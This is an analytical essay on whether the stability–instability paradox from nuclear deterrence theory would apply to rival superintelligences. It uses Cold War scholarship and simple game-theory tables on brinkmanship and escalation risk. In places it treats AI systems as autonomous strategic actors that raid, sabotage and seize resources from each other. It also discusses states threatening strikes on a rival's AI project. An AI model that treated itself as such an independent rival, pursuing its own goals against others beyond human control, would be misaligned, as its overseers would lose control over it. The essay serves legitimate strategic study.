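# The stability–instability paradox between superintelligences

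## Deterrence, second strikes and strategic stability

The stability–instability paradox holds that when two rivals can destroy each other, the more securely they deter all-out war, the more likely conflict below that level becomes. The political scientist Glenn Snyder set it out in 1965, and scholars have since applied it mostly to nuclear states. It may also apply to superintelligences, AI systems far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If two of them came to deter each other almost perfectly, they might carry on their conflict through raids, sabotage and small seizures, or they might settle it. Nobody is known to have built such a system, so the vocabulary and most of the evidence come from states with nuclear weapons.

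### Retaliation and the second strike

Deterring an opponent means convincing it that an act would bring it more harm than gain. With nuclear weapons, the harm comes from retaliation. Michael Gerson recounts in Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013) that two American writers drew opposite lessons from the atomic bomb in 1946. Bernard Brodie saw the bomb as a threat to cities and concluded that no victory would be worth having against an enemy able to reply in kind. William Borden expected a war between bases, in which the side that struck first would attack the other's nuclear forces and leave the cities for later. Deterrence as Brodie understood it could fail if such a strike destroyed the enemy's means of retaliation.

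A first strike is the opening attack of an all-out war, and Borden described its most dangerous form. A second strike is the victim's retaliation with whatever forces survive. Second-strike capability is the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker after absorbing its best first strike.

Many commentators of the 1950s assumed that any nuclear arsenal gave its owner a second-strike capability. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, argued that it did not. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would be enough to make aggression a folly, even for an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that such an enemy would aim the missiles at the bombers. He put each bomber's chance of surviving at about one in a million, even if the ten stood at different bases in very strong shelters. Deterrence depends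 on the force left after the attack, and Wohlstetter listed six requirements that such a force must meet. It must run safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the strike, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences, and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated.

Wohlstetter also warned against assuming that the level of damage an attacker would find unacceptable is fixed. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered. He argued that deterrence depends on how the attacker compares the risks of striking and not striking. A government that faced disaster in a peripheral war, or revolt among its satellites, might decide that a surprise attack was the smaller risk.

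A second strike that is certain and overwhelming makes that comparison easy. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Contemplating Strategic Stability*, by 1969, when the superpowers began negotiating limits on their forces, the accepted standard was that each should be able to suffer a large-scale nuclear attack and still retaliate so destructively that no gain could outweigh the damage. Some policymakers on both sides never accepted this standard and kept looking for a way out of mutual vulnerability.

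### The narrow and the broad sense of stability

"Strategic stability" has no agreed definition. *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton, 2013) reports a classification by Edward Warner, an American defence official who worked on the New START arms treaty. The narrowest definition is that nobody has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build up a nuclear force. A broader one is the absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states, and some governments use the term more broadly still, to mean peaceful relations in general.

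In a joint statement of June 1990, the United States and the Soviet Union leaned towards the narrow sense of strategic stability. They agreed to remove incentives for a first strike and to favour weapons likely to survive one (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990). In *Strategic Stability in the Changing World*, Trenin (2019) considers the narrow sense out of date and wants a definition that covers any military confrontation between nuclear powers.

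Strategic stability is used here in the narrow sense, meaning that neither side gains by starting all-out war and both know it. If it meant that neither side had an incentive to start any war, a border war would be a failure of stability, and the paradox's claim that stability encourages border wars would contradict itself.

Acton proposes an even narrower definition, in which a crisis is unstable only when a state might use nuclear weapons because it fears its opponent is about to do so. This excludes a weak state that uses them to halt a conventional invasion. He separates the two cases because better-protected missiles reduce the fear of a surprise attack but don't correct an imbalance in conventional forces, and using one term for both problems hides the trade-offs between them. This is a fair point about nuclear policy, but the wider definition is better here because an all-out attack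 launched for gain would end mutual deterrence just as surely as one launched out of fear.

### What near-perfect stability requires

Mutual deterrence is close to perfect when three things hold:

1. Neither side can disarm the other.
2. Both sides know this.
3. The chance of all-out war by accident is close to zero.

A small game shows the effect of the first two. Rivals A and B each choose whether to wait or to strike. For illustration, peace is worth 0 and full devastation −100. Suppose first that both forces are vulnerable, so that a surprise attack destroys most of the victim's weapons and the attacker loses only 10 from the weakened retaliation. If both strike at once, each loses 60. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

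| Vulnerable forces | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −100, −10 |
| **A strikes** | −10, −100 | −60, −60 |

Neither side gains from war here, since peace is worth 0 and striking a side that waits is worth −10. But A can't be sure that B will wait. If A thinks B will strike with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is −100*p* from waiting and −10(1 − *p*) − 60*p* = −10 − 50*p* from striking. Striking is therefore better once *p* exceeds 0.2. B can do the same calculation, and knows that A can. So A's fear gives B a reason to be afraid, which makes A more afraid. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) examined whether this cycle could lead two rational players to attack even if they fully understood the situation.

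The same table can describe Wohlstetter's desperate government. If waiting means a defeat elsewhere that A values at −30, then striking, which A values at −10, looks better to A even when it is certain that B will not attack.

Now give both sides forces that survive.

| Secure forces | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −100, −100 |
| **A strikes** | −100, −100 | −100, −100 |

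Waiting is still worth −100*p* to A, but striking now means losing 100 whatever B does. Waiting is better at every value of *p* below 1, even if A is losing that war elsewhere. With real forces, striking first would still give a slight advantage, because a surprise attack nearly always destroys something. Suppose the attacker loses 95 instead of 100, and each side loses 97 when both strike. A then does better by striking only if *p* is above about 97 per cent, compared with 20 per cent in the vulnerable case.

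An undated university page, *The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War*, expresses a similar idea as a formula. Each side's penalty for waiting is the damage it can do by striking first minus the damage it can do by striking second. Instability is the product of the two penalties, so it is large when both forces are vulnerable and zero when either is secure. By this measure, American superiority between 1962 and 1967 was stable, even though the Soviet force was vulnerable.

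This is a weak form of stability, because the stronger side could strike without suffering much in return, and the weaker side knows it. Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, evidently did not want to rely on it. Schelling recalls in his foreword to Colby and Gerson's volume that senators asked McNamara why he was pleased to see the Soviets build invulnerable forces. McNamara answered that Moscow could not think of attacking unless it believed itself vulnerable to an American attack.

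The second condition, like McNamara's answer, depends on what the adversary believes. If B's forces are secure but A thinks a surprise attack would destroy them, A reasons from the first table and learns of its mistake too late. A second-strike force therefore deters only adversaries who know about it. Such mistakes are hard to correct because states hide their weapons. Wohlstetter's example was the physicist P. M. S. Blackett, who published an optimistic account of the nuclear balance in 1956. Blackett thought it unlikely that anyone had made a hydrogen bomb small enough for an intercontinental missile, but secret work had already made that assumption out of date, and the calculations he based on it were no longer valid.

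Each side also needs evidence about the other's intentions. The physicist Leo Szilard noticed that a state might want to give foreign spies immunity from prosecution, since they may be the only people who can convince their own government that no surprise attack is coming. The forum page *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, which is about Schelling's book, quotes a passage containing this remark.

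Neither table includes accidents. In both, war begins when someone who knows the facts chooses it. Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, argued that accidents do not cause wars by themselves but matter when they trigger someone's decision to go to war. A government with secure forces can wait out a false alarm, and a rival that knows this can wait too. Accidental war is therefore less likely when both sides have secure forces and each knows that the other does.

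The payoffs in the second table do not rule out war, as Schelling's comparison of two ways to protect a missile force shows. A state can bury its missiles or hide them at sea, or it can leave them exposed and rely on launching them within fifteen minutes of a warning. If both rivals choose the fast launch and it works as designed, neither can disarm the other, both know it, and their payoffs are those of the second table. But a convincing false alarm could still start a war, because it pushes *p* close to 1, where A no longer has a reason to wait under those payoffs.

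Protecting weapons from attack can make accidents more likely. Acton points out that when a state disperses its mobile missiles and submarines in a crisis, they become harder to destroy, but the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch rises, especially if commanders have advance authority to fire. Schelling notes that bombers kept in the air on alert may have more accidents, but they ease the pressure to act on doubtful evidence. Whether such measures reduce the overall danger depends on the system, which is a good reason to treat accident as a separate condition. American and Soviet negotiators did so in 1990, when they listed accident and miscalculation separately from first-strike incentives.

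"Accident" has to be read broadly. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, a 2026 essay on Schelling's ideas, distinguishes accidental war from inadvertent escalation, in which a limited conflict escalates out of control. Both end in an all-out war that nobody chose, so near-perfect stability has to exclude both. The risk also has to stay "close to zero" for as long as the rivalry lasts, because a risk of 1 per cent a year adds up to about 40 per cent over fifty years.

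Robert Jervis, a political scientist whom Acton quotes, doubted that arms control could ever bring the danger of undesired escalation that low. He also warned that if it did, "too much stability could make the world safe for coercion and violence." Nuclear states may never have fully tested that possibility, but near-perfect deterrence between superintelligences would bring it about.

### Superintelligence and three kinds of deterrence

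*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. By early December 2026 no publicly known system met that definition, though developers had begun to talk as if one were near. Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the paper and is now Meta's chief AI officer, thinks raw intelligence is no longer the main obstacle and that AI still lacks specialist know-how, infrastructure and experimentation (Raj, *Superintelligence is arriving*, 2026). He pointed to the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers. A mathematician at Anthropic had claimed a proof on 21 November with the help of the company's Claude model, and others were still checking it when Raj wrote.

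According to the commentator Zvi in *AI #197*, the newest frontier model at that point was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Noam Brown of OpenAI claimed that it surpasses the best humans "in some domains". In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi agreed that the model is intelligent but complained that it has great trouble working out what its user wants. These assessments fall some way short of "nearly all cognitive tasks". OpenAI itself describes superintelligence as still to come. Its *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how smart such systems should become relative to people. Constantin (2026) covered the proposal on 30 November in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

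Writers on AI and deterrence often run together three relationships that have little in common beyond the word.

| Relationship | Act to deter | Threat that deters it |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligences deter each other | All-out attack by either | Retaliation by the survivor |
| States use AI in their armed forces | Nuclear or other major attack by a state | Retaliation by a state, with AI in support |
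| States threaten a rival's AI project | A bid to build dominant AI | Sabotage of the project |

Very little published work deals with superintelligences that deter each other. Far more covers AI in the forces of nuclear states, where the worry is that AI could undo the first condition of stability. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine AI that exposes missile submarines by making the oceans "transparent", AI that locates mobile launchers on land, and missile defences good enough to stop a retaliatory strike. They also describe "subnuclear dominance", in which AI lets a state subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence stays intact. This is close to Snyder's subject, but the actors are still governments, and the highest level of escalation is still nuclear.

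The same paper's main proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, belongs in the last row of the table. Under it, a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, by cyberattack or, at the extreme, by strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to nuclear deterrence, but the sabotage threat works because AI projects are easy to damage, whereas a second strike works because the forces behind it are hard to destroy.

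## Snyder's paradox and its two explanations

Glenn Snyder set out the paradox in "The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror", a 1965 essay about the United States, the Soviet Union and their allies. The "balance of terror" was the nuclear stand-off between the superpowers. The "balance of power" was the older contest of armies, navies and air forces, which continued below the nuclear level. Snyder wrote that the more stable the nuclear balance is, "the lower the stability of the overall balance at its lower levels of violence". Kurita quotes this central claim in *Revisiting Strategic Stability*, a study of nuclear rivalries.

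Snyder's condition was that both sides know that neither has a "full first-strike capability", meaning the power to destroy the other's means of retaliation in one blow. They will then be "less inhibited about initiating conventional war, and about the limited use of nuclear weapons". Unlike near-perfect stability, this condition does not require the chance of accidental all-out war to be close to zero.

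Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare*, which is about states that use AI in their armed forces, quotes the same sentence but leaves out the words about conventional war. Johnson dates the essay to 1961 in his text, though his footnote gives 1965. He may have confused it with Snyder's book *Deterrence and Defense*, which came out in 1961.

Snyder had Europe in mind, where Western governments worried about the Soviet Union's larger army. According to Kapur (2005), in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace*, NATO had fewer than 25 effective divisions in 1955, while the Soviet Union had 28 to 30 in Eastern Europe and another 60 to 70 in the western part of its own territory. Later analysts questioned whether the Soviet advantage was that large, but at the time the United States relied on the threat of nuclear retaliation to make up for it. Once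 the Soviet Union could retaliate with nuclear weapons of its own, carrying out that threat would have been suicidal. The two arsenals therefore protected West Germany less from a conventional invasion as they became more secure.

### Earlier and later versions

Others had seen the problem before Snyder. The British military writer B. H. Liddell Hart argued that the hydrogen bomb made full-scale war less likely and, to the same extent, "increases the possibility of limited war pursued by widespread local aggression". Krepon, in *The Stability-Instability Paradox, Misperception, and Escalation Control in South Asia*, dates the sentence to 1954 and cites a reprint in Liddell Hart's 1960 book. The date is very probably right, because the book contains three essays, written in 1952, 1954 and 1956, according to Max Beloff's review in The Spectator, *Former Weapons* (1960). Beloff summarised the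 argument as saying that the bombs' use became less probable as they became more numerous and horrifying, so they would not deter a country that relied on conventional arms or subversion.

The Eisenhower administration announced a policy of "massive retaliation" in 1954, partly, according to Krepon, to warn the Soviet Union against local aggression. It soon qualified the policy because few people believed the threat. In his 1961 book, Snyder wrote that the Soviets still had "a range of minor ventures which they can undertake with impunity".

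Liddell Hart attributed the paradox to the weapon, which was so destructive that nobody would want to use it. Snyder attributed it to the security of both sides' retaliatory forces, so equally destructive but vulnerable weapons would not have the same effect. If the paradox extends to superintelligences, it must be in Snyder's version, because nobody knows what their weapons would be, but one can still ask whether each could retaliate.

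Scholars also often quote a version by Robert Jervis, from *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984). He argued that the more firmly the military balance rules out all-out nuclear war, the "less stable at lower levels of violence" it becomes. The paradox is then a matter of degree, and even a small gain in stability at the nuclear level should slightly reduce stability at lower levels. Jervis thought the logic sound but, as Johnson reports, did not trust governments to keep a real conflict from escalating.

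### More frequent, more violent, or in place of something worse

Kurita complains that scholars use the paradox widely without agreeing on what it means. They disagree partly because they merge several claims about what happens to limited conflict.

Suppose that without secure deterrence, two rivals would fight ten border clashes in fifty years, each killing 100 people, and one all-out war. With secure deterrence, limited conflict might become more frequent, with twenty such clashes, or more violent, with ten clashes that each kill 1,000 people. The quarrel that would have caused the all-out war might also lead to a conventional war instead, which would increase limited conflict but probably greatly reduce total deaths.

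Krepon describes the Cold War mainly as replacement, with nuclear weapons channelling the superpowers' competition into safer pursuits such as proxy wars. Kurita expects aggression to become both more frequent and more intense. But he adds that while secure deterrence gives a dissatisfied state more freedom to act, its government must still decide whether to use that freedom. Snyder's phrase "less inhibited" fits this reading, since a government can be less inhibited and still choose not to act.

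These claims need different evidence. A historian can count clashes and deaths before and after two states acquire nuclear weapons, but showing replacement also requires estimating how likely a larger war would have been without the weapons. The difference also affects whether the result is regrettable. If raids replace annihilation, the rivalry has improved, even if the raids never stop. If secure deterrence causes raids between rivals that would otherwise have left each other alone, the raids are a harm to weigh against the lower risk of annihilation.

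### How much lies below all-out war

The paradox covers more than the guerrillas and border skirmishes that many people associate with it. Snyder's sentence includes conventional war and limited nuclear use, and the attack that NATO feared would have involved dozens of divisions. All of these count as limited conflict in the sense used here, provided that both sides stop short of all-out war. Kapur uses "limited" more narrowly, for conflicts in which guerrillas or proxies do the fighting, or in which regular armies do not cross official borders on a scale that could inflict catastrophic defeat. He calls anything larger a full-scale conventional conflict.

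The paradox alone therefore gives no reason to expect small or hidden attacks. Kurita predicts them for nuclear states by adding two assumptions: the state that wants to change the status quo has the weaker army, and its opponent will answer an attack in proportion. Such a state can plausibly threaten to use nuclear weapons if an invasion puts its survival at risk, but not over a counter-raid the size of its own raid. Because an exchange of raids could grow into a conventional war, which the weaker state would lose, it is safer for that state to probe a disputed front line or use paramilitary forces and proxies.

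A state with the stronger army has much less reason to hold back in this way. If the Soviet army was as strong as the West feared, the Soviet Union could have hoped to invade openly and win. So even if the paradox holds for superintelligences, the scale of their conflict would depend on how evenly matched they were below the level of all-out war, and on how each expected the other to respond.

### Red lines and brinkmanship

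Scholars also disagree about why secure deterrence would lead to limited conflict. Kapur found this confusion in the literature on India and Pakistan. Sumit Ganguly, for example, attributed the violence there to "fear of nuclear escalation", whereas Kenneth Waltz attributed it to "the impossibility of fighting at high levels". These explanations conflict over whether the fighting could become nuclear. Kapur does not credit either side with a fully developed theory. Christopher Watterson later separated the two ideas into rival models of the paradox, which Johnson adopts.

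The red-line explanation is that limited conflict increases because both sides trust that it will not escalate to all-out war. Such a war would destroy the things each side values most, and no border province is worth that. Each side knows the other has reached the same conclusion, so an attacker can disregard all-out war and weigh the prize against the losses it expects from a local fight. The result depends on the forces each side can bring to that fight. According to Johnson, this is the dominant view among both scholars and policymakers.

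On the brinkmanship explanation, limited conflict gives a state leverage because it might escalate. A government can't credibly threaten to destroy itself deliberately over a border province, but it can start or prolong a fight that could get out of hand. Troops may panic, commanders may misread orders, and each side may answer the other's moves with bigger ones. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". Both sides run the risk, and the one less willing to bear it makes concessions. Resolve, the willingness to run risks for the prize, therefore matters more than military strength.

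The two explanations lead to opposite predictions about escalation risk:

- If the red-line explanation is right, the chance that a limited conflict ends in all-out war is negligible, and lowering it further brings more conflict.
- If the brinkmanship explanation is right, the chance is large enough to frighten people, and lowering it takes away the pressure that made the conflict worth starting.

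The risk of escalation can also be too high for brinkmanship to work. Kapur, who thinks this risk helps to explain Pakistan's attacks on India, adds that an extremely high risk would deter even small attacks. Some risk gives an attacker leverage, but hardly anyone would start a clash that was likely to turn nuclear at once.

Kapur uses the name "stability/instability paradox" only for the red-line mechanism, so he concludes that the paradox does not explain the violence in South Asia. He also defines strategic stability as a low probability that conventional war will become nuclear, which requires more than neither side gaining by starting an all-out war. Johnson treats brinkmanship as part of the paradox. He and Kapur can therefore agree on why a war happened but disagree about whether the paradox applies to it.

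Bell and Macdonald (2019) argue that different models fit different nuclear crises. They sort crises into four types by how strong the incentives are to use nuclear weapons first and how well leaders can control escalation. They name two of these types "stability-instability" and "brinkmanship", and apply the scheme to cases ranging from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to tensions between the United States and North Korea. This approach seems sensible, but it means that we can infer little about one rivalry from showing a mechanism at work in another.

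Johnson sides with brinkmanship. He notes that Snyder had listed ways in which a limited conflict could upset the nuclear balance. He also wrote two fictional scenarios in which the United States and China use AI-enabled weapons in a crisis over Taiwan, and a limited clash leads to nuclear use that nobody intended. Johnson offers the scenarios as illustrations, not as predictions or proof. They show that such escalation is imaginable, but they can't show how likely it is, because Johnson chose every event in them.

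### One seizure, two explanations

A hypothetical border seizure shows the difference. State A wants a valley that belongs to state B and is worth 3 to each of them. A local fight lowers each side's payoff by 1, and all-out war leaves each with a payoff of −100. A local fight becomes an all-out war with probability *r*.

Suppose first that B has a garrison in the valley and A is strong enough to overrun it for good. Unless all-out war follows, A gains 3 from attacking and loses 1 in the fighting, so its expected payoff is 2(1 − *r*) − 100*r*, or 2 − 102*r*. Staying at home is worth 0, so A attacks if *r* is below about 2 per cent. If *r* is 5 per cent, A expects to lose about 3 by attacking, so it stays at home. This fits the red-line explanation, since A attacks only when it trusts that the fight will remain local.

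Now suppose the valley is empty and A's troops can walk in unopposed. B has the stronger army nearby and could take the valley back, but only by starting a fight that carries the same chance *r* of all-out war. B's payoff is −3 if it gives up the valley. If it fights, its expected payoff is −(1 − *r*) − 100*r*, or −1 − 99*r*. B therefore counterattacks if *r* is below about 2 per cent, and A foresees this and stays out. If *r* is 5 per cent, B's expected payoff from fighting is about −6, so it gives up the valley. A can now take it because the danger of all-out war deters B from fighting back.

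| Chance that a fight becomes all-out war | A must fight to take the valley | B must fight to get it back |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | A attacks | A stays out |
| 5 per cent | A stays out | A walks in |

The risk of escalation restrains whichever side has to take the next dangerous step. Cutting that risk from 5 per cent to almost nothing therefore causes a seizure when A has to do the fighting, and prevents one when B does.

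When A walks into the empty valley, it is gambling that B won't fight. If B valued the valley at 10, it would fight at any risk below about 9 per cent, so at a risk of 5 per cent A would have misjudged B and would expect to lose about 6 in the fight.

NATO's Cold War policy applied the same principle, which shows that defenders can practise brinkmanship too. According to Kapur, the United States stationed troops in Europe partly as a trip wire, so that a Soviet invasion would involve American forces at once. It also placed nuclear weapons there that an advancing army would have either attacked or caused NATO to use. These measures left the next dangerous step to Moscow. Kurita recounts that some Western strategists thought even a slight risk of an all-out war that nobody wanted would be enough to deter an invasion.

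An observer who knew only that A had taken the valley without setting off all-out war could not tell which explanation was right. A's conduct would be better evidence. If A is confident that the fight will stay local, it has reason to keep its aims modest and reassure B. If it hopes to frighten B into giving way, it has reason to put its nuclear forces on alert and talk about catastrophe. Both explanations can be partly true of one seizure, since A may attack because it thinks escalation is impossible while B gives way because it thinks escalation is likely. But this requires them to disagree about the risk, which is less plausible when deterrence is close to perfect and both sides know it.

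Near-perfect deterrence also leaves little room for brinkmanship, since it requires the chance of accidental all-out war to be close to zero. How close it must be depends on the stakes. If B stood to lose 10,000 in an all-out war instead of 100, B would abandon the valley at any risk above about 0.02 per cent. Superintelligences might have much more to lose than a state does, in which case one of them could exploit a risk that looks negligible to human observers.

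### The argument for superintelligences

Snyder, Kapur and Kurita wrote about nuclear states, and Johnson about states that use AI in their forces. To carry the paradox over to superintelligences that deter each other, an argument needs roughly these premises:

1. Each rival reliably deters the other from all-out war.
2. The rivals still want incompatible things.
3. Some hostile acts gain something for the side that commits them, yet do not merit all-out retaliation.
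4. Such acts grow more attractive as the risk of escalation falls.
5. No settlement serves both sides better than continued conflict.

The conclusion is that the rivals will keep fighting short of all-out war, and will do so more than if deterrence were less secure.

Premise 2 is necessary because secure retaliation does not by itself give anyone a reason to attack. At least one rival must also want to change the existing division of territory, resources or influence. Kapur argues that if NATO had had the stronger army in Cold War Europe, it would probably have used it to defend what it had rather than to attack the Soviets. A superintelligence content with its share would probably have no reason to attack a weaker rival either.

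Premise 3 depends on how much all-out retaliation would hurt the side that carries it out. If B answered the loss of the valley with an all-out attack, it would turn a loss of 3 into a loss of 100. A threat to do so is hard to believe, so A can take the valley with little fear of it. B has more reason to retaliate against an attack on its means of retaliation, because such an attack could leave it unable to deter anything afterwards. Premise 3 therefore covers only acts that gain the attacker something and leave the victim's second-strike capability intact.

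Premise 4 restates the red-line explanation. It holds for the garrisoned valley but not the empty one. If it is false, the rivals may still fight below the level of all-out war, but better deterrence would not increase that fighting.

The argument includes premise 5 because fighting is wasteful. Suppose there is no risk of escalation and A is about to overrun B's garrison. After subtracting its losses in the fight, A will gain 2, while B will lose 4, counting both the valley and its own losses in the fight. If B instead paid A 3 to leave the valley alone, each would be better off by 1 than if they fought. Any payment between 2 and 4 leaves both better off than fighting. If the rivals can find such a bargain and rely on each other to keep it, they have no reason to fight over the valley, however safe the fighting would be.

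## What formal models predict as escalation risk falls

The argument that the paradox applies to superintelligences assumes that limited attacks become more attractive as the risk of escalation falls. In the valley example, this was true when the attacker had to overrun a garrison but not when the valley was empty. Formal models provide a more demanding test because their players can prepare for a fight, choose how much force to use and misjudge each other.

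Few formal models deal with the paradox. Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, knew of none that focused on it, though some had addressed it explicitly, including one by Frank Zagare and Marc Kilgour. None of this literature models superintelligences, and most of it is about nuclear states. But Zagare and Kilgour (2000), in *Perfect Deterrence*, give nuclear weapons no special status and think that, with suitable changes, their models could cover organised groups or even individuals.

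### A threat that leaves something to chance

Two secure arsenals don't cancel each other out, even though neither side can believably threaten all-out war. The political scientist Robert Powell explains why in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (2003), using Thomas Schelling's idea of a threat that leaves something to chance, which is also the basis of the brinkmanship explanation. Schelling devoted a chapter to the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), first published in 1960.

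A state might, for example, send warships to block a strait and keep them there while the other side's submarines close in. A nervous captain or a faulty radar could then start a war that neither government wants. Both sides face the same risk of disaster, and each must repeatedly decide whether to stay or back down.

Powell defines a state's resolve as the greatest risk of a nuclear strike that it will run to prevail. If *W*, *L* and *D* are the values it puts on winning, backing down and all-out war, its resolve is (*W* − *L*)/(*W* − *D*). Suppose the valley is worth 3 to A, who wants it, and 10 to B, who holds it, and all-out war is worth −100 to each. A will run a risk of up to 3/103, or about 3 per cent. B will run up to 10 per cent to avoid losing the valley.

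If both know these figures, no crisis occurs. A can see that B will outlast it, so escalating would only expose A to danger before it backed down. Brinkmanship crises therefore require uncertainty about which side is more resolute, and they break out when each side thinks it is probably the more resolute one. Two superintelligences that could judge each other's stakes accurately would have few such crises, no matter how insecure their deterrence was.

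Kilgour and Zagare (2007), in *Explaining Limited Conflicts*, doubt that leaders in real crises compete to take risks, because American and Soviet leaders were extremely cautious in the worst moments of the Cold War. Powell had already answered an earlier version of this objection by arguing that a leader may dread every step and still take the next one because backing down looks worse. He cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who concluded that American officials in the Cuban missile crisis accepted a certain risk of nuclear war and used it to influence Soviet choices. Powell is right that caution is compatible with brinkmanship, but we would also expect caution from leaders who weren't practising brinkmanship, so it can't settle the matter.

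### When more force brings more risk

The balance of military strength plays almost no role in standard accounts of brinkmanship. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, found this hard to reconcile with crises in which leaders had to trade off power against risk. In his model, a challenger that uses more force improves its chance of winning but also makes escalation to nuclear war more likely. The challenger uses less force when the defender is likely to be more resolute.

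Powell calls a strategic balance less stable when this trade-off is sharper, meaning that a given increase in force adds more risk. He finds that a less stable balance makes conflict at high levels of violence less likely and conflict at lower levels more likely. Greater stability should therefore make large limited wars more likely and small ones less likely.

A simplified example shows why. An attacker wants a prize worth 10 and can choose a small or a large attack. The small attack costs 1 and succeeds 40 per cent of the time. The large attack costs 2, succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and is four times as likely to set off an all-out war, which would cost the attacker a further 100.

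| Risk of all-out war (small attack / large attack) | Payoff from small attack | Payoff from large attack | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% / 16% | −1 | −10 | No attack |
| 2% / 8% | 1 | −2 | Small attack |
| 0 / 0 | 3 | 6 | Large attack |

The danger of escalation gives the attacker a reason to use less force. As that danger falls, the attacker first moves from peace to raiding, and then from raiding to invasion once a small attack carries an escalation risk below 1 per cent. In Powell's own game, the defender also responds, and the players may be unsure of each other's resolve.

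If Powell is right, attacks stay small when the balance is still somewhat dangerous, so superintelligences with near-perfect deterrence would have less reason to limit theirs. This contradicts the common view that secure deterrence leads to endless small attacks. The threat of deliberate retaliation would still limit them, because an attack large enough to threaten the victim's survival or its second-strike capability could provoke an all-out response even without an accident.

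An attacker may also be able to reduce the trade-off between force and escalation risk by choosing its methods well. *Threading the Needle* (2025), a study of coercion between nuclear-armed states, argues that a challenger needs a conventional option that can succeed militarily without crossing the escalation thresholds it wants to observe. A superintelligence would presumably be good at finding such options. If so, it could use more force at the same risk, even if neither side's second-strike forces had changed.

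### A war with three possible endings

Powell assumes that more force always brings more risk. The political scientist Peter Schram points out that it can also bring a quicker victory, which leaves less time for accidents. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, models a dispute between two nuclear states over something that neither would deliberately start a nuclear war to keep. It has three steps:

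1. The defender chooses its conventional forces, which determine *p*, its chance of victory if a war ends conventionally. A higher *p* costs more.
2. The challenger decides whether to challenge. If it stays at home, the defender keeps the prize.
3. If there is a challenge, the defender either yields the prize or fights.

A war can end in victory for either side or in a nuclear exchange. Schram gives each kind of ending a hazard rate, which is how fast it tends to arrive while the war continues. The hazard rate for a nuclear exchange is *n*. The hazard rate for a conventional victory is α/(*p*(1 − *p*)), where α sets the pace of the fighting. This rate is lowest when *p* is 0.5, so evenly matched armies fight longest. When *p* is 0.95, a conventional victory tends to arrive about five times as fast as when *p* is 0.5.

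Adding the two gives the total hazard, *h* = *n* + α/(*p*(1 − *p*)). The chance that the war ends in catastrophe is *n*/*h*, and its expected length is 1/*h*. Both sides also pay a running cost for as long as they fight. A side's expected payoff from war is therefore

[(conventional hazard × its chance of victory × value of the prize) − (*n* × cost of catastrophe) − running cost] / *h*.

The defender compares this with yielding, which is worth 0 to it once it has paid for its forces. The challenger compares it with not challenging, which is also worth 0.

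In this example, *p* stays at 0.5 and α at 0.1 as escalation risk falls, so the conventional hazard stays at 0.4. The prize is worth 1 to each side, catastrophe lowers each side's payoff by 100, and fighting lowers it by 0.04 per unit of time. War is then worth (0.16 − 100*n*)/(*n* + 0.4) to each side.

At *n* = 0.02, a war has a 4.8 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe and is worth about −4.4. The defender would rather yield, and the challenger, expecting this, takes the prize unopposed. At *n* = 0.0002, the chance of catastrophe is 0.05 per cent and war is worth about 0.35. The defender would now rather fight, and the challenger knows this but attacks anyway because 0.35 is better than nothing. The outcome changes from a bloodless seizure to a war as *n* falls past 0.0016, where the chance of catastrophe is about 0.4 per cent.

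If the challenger's running cost rises to 0.25, war is worth less than 0 to the challenger at any value of *n*. At the higher risk, the challenger still takes the prize because the defender won't fight, so it never incurs that cost. Lowering the risk restores deterrence in this case, because the defender would then fight and the challenger no longer tries to take the prize.

If the prize is worth 12 to the defender and fighting itself does little harm to either side, the defender will fight at either level of escalation risk. The challenger therefore attacks when the risk is 0.05 per cent but not when it is 4.8 per cent.

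| | 4.8% risk of catastrophe | 0.05% risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Prize worth 1 to each, cheap fighting | Unopposed seizure | War |
| Prize worth 1 to each, costly fighting for the challenger | Unopposed seizure | No challenge |
| Prize worth 12 to the defender, cheap fighting | No challenge | War |

Whether the premise holds depends on what counts as conflict. In these examples, lower risk never replaces war with peace, and in two of them it causes war. But it also ends unopposed seizures, because defenders become willing to resist. Schram proves more generally that the range of disputes that lead to war widens as *n* falls, while the number of challenges, which includes unopposed seizures, can rise or fall.

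So far the defender's chance of victory has been fixed at one half. If the defender can choose its forces, it needs enough to be willing to fight and to make war unattractive to the challenger. With small losses from fighting and a prize worth 1 to each side, the forces it needs change with *n* as follows.

| *n* | Chance of victory the defender needs in order to deter |
|---|---|
| 0.0002 | No chance is high enough |
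| 0.0012 | 62.5% |
| 0.0016 | 50% |
| 0.02 | 95% |

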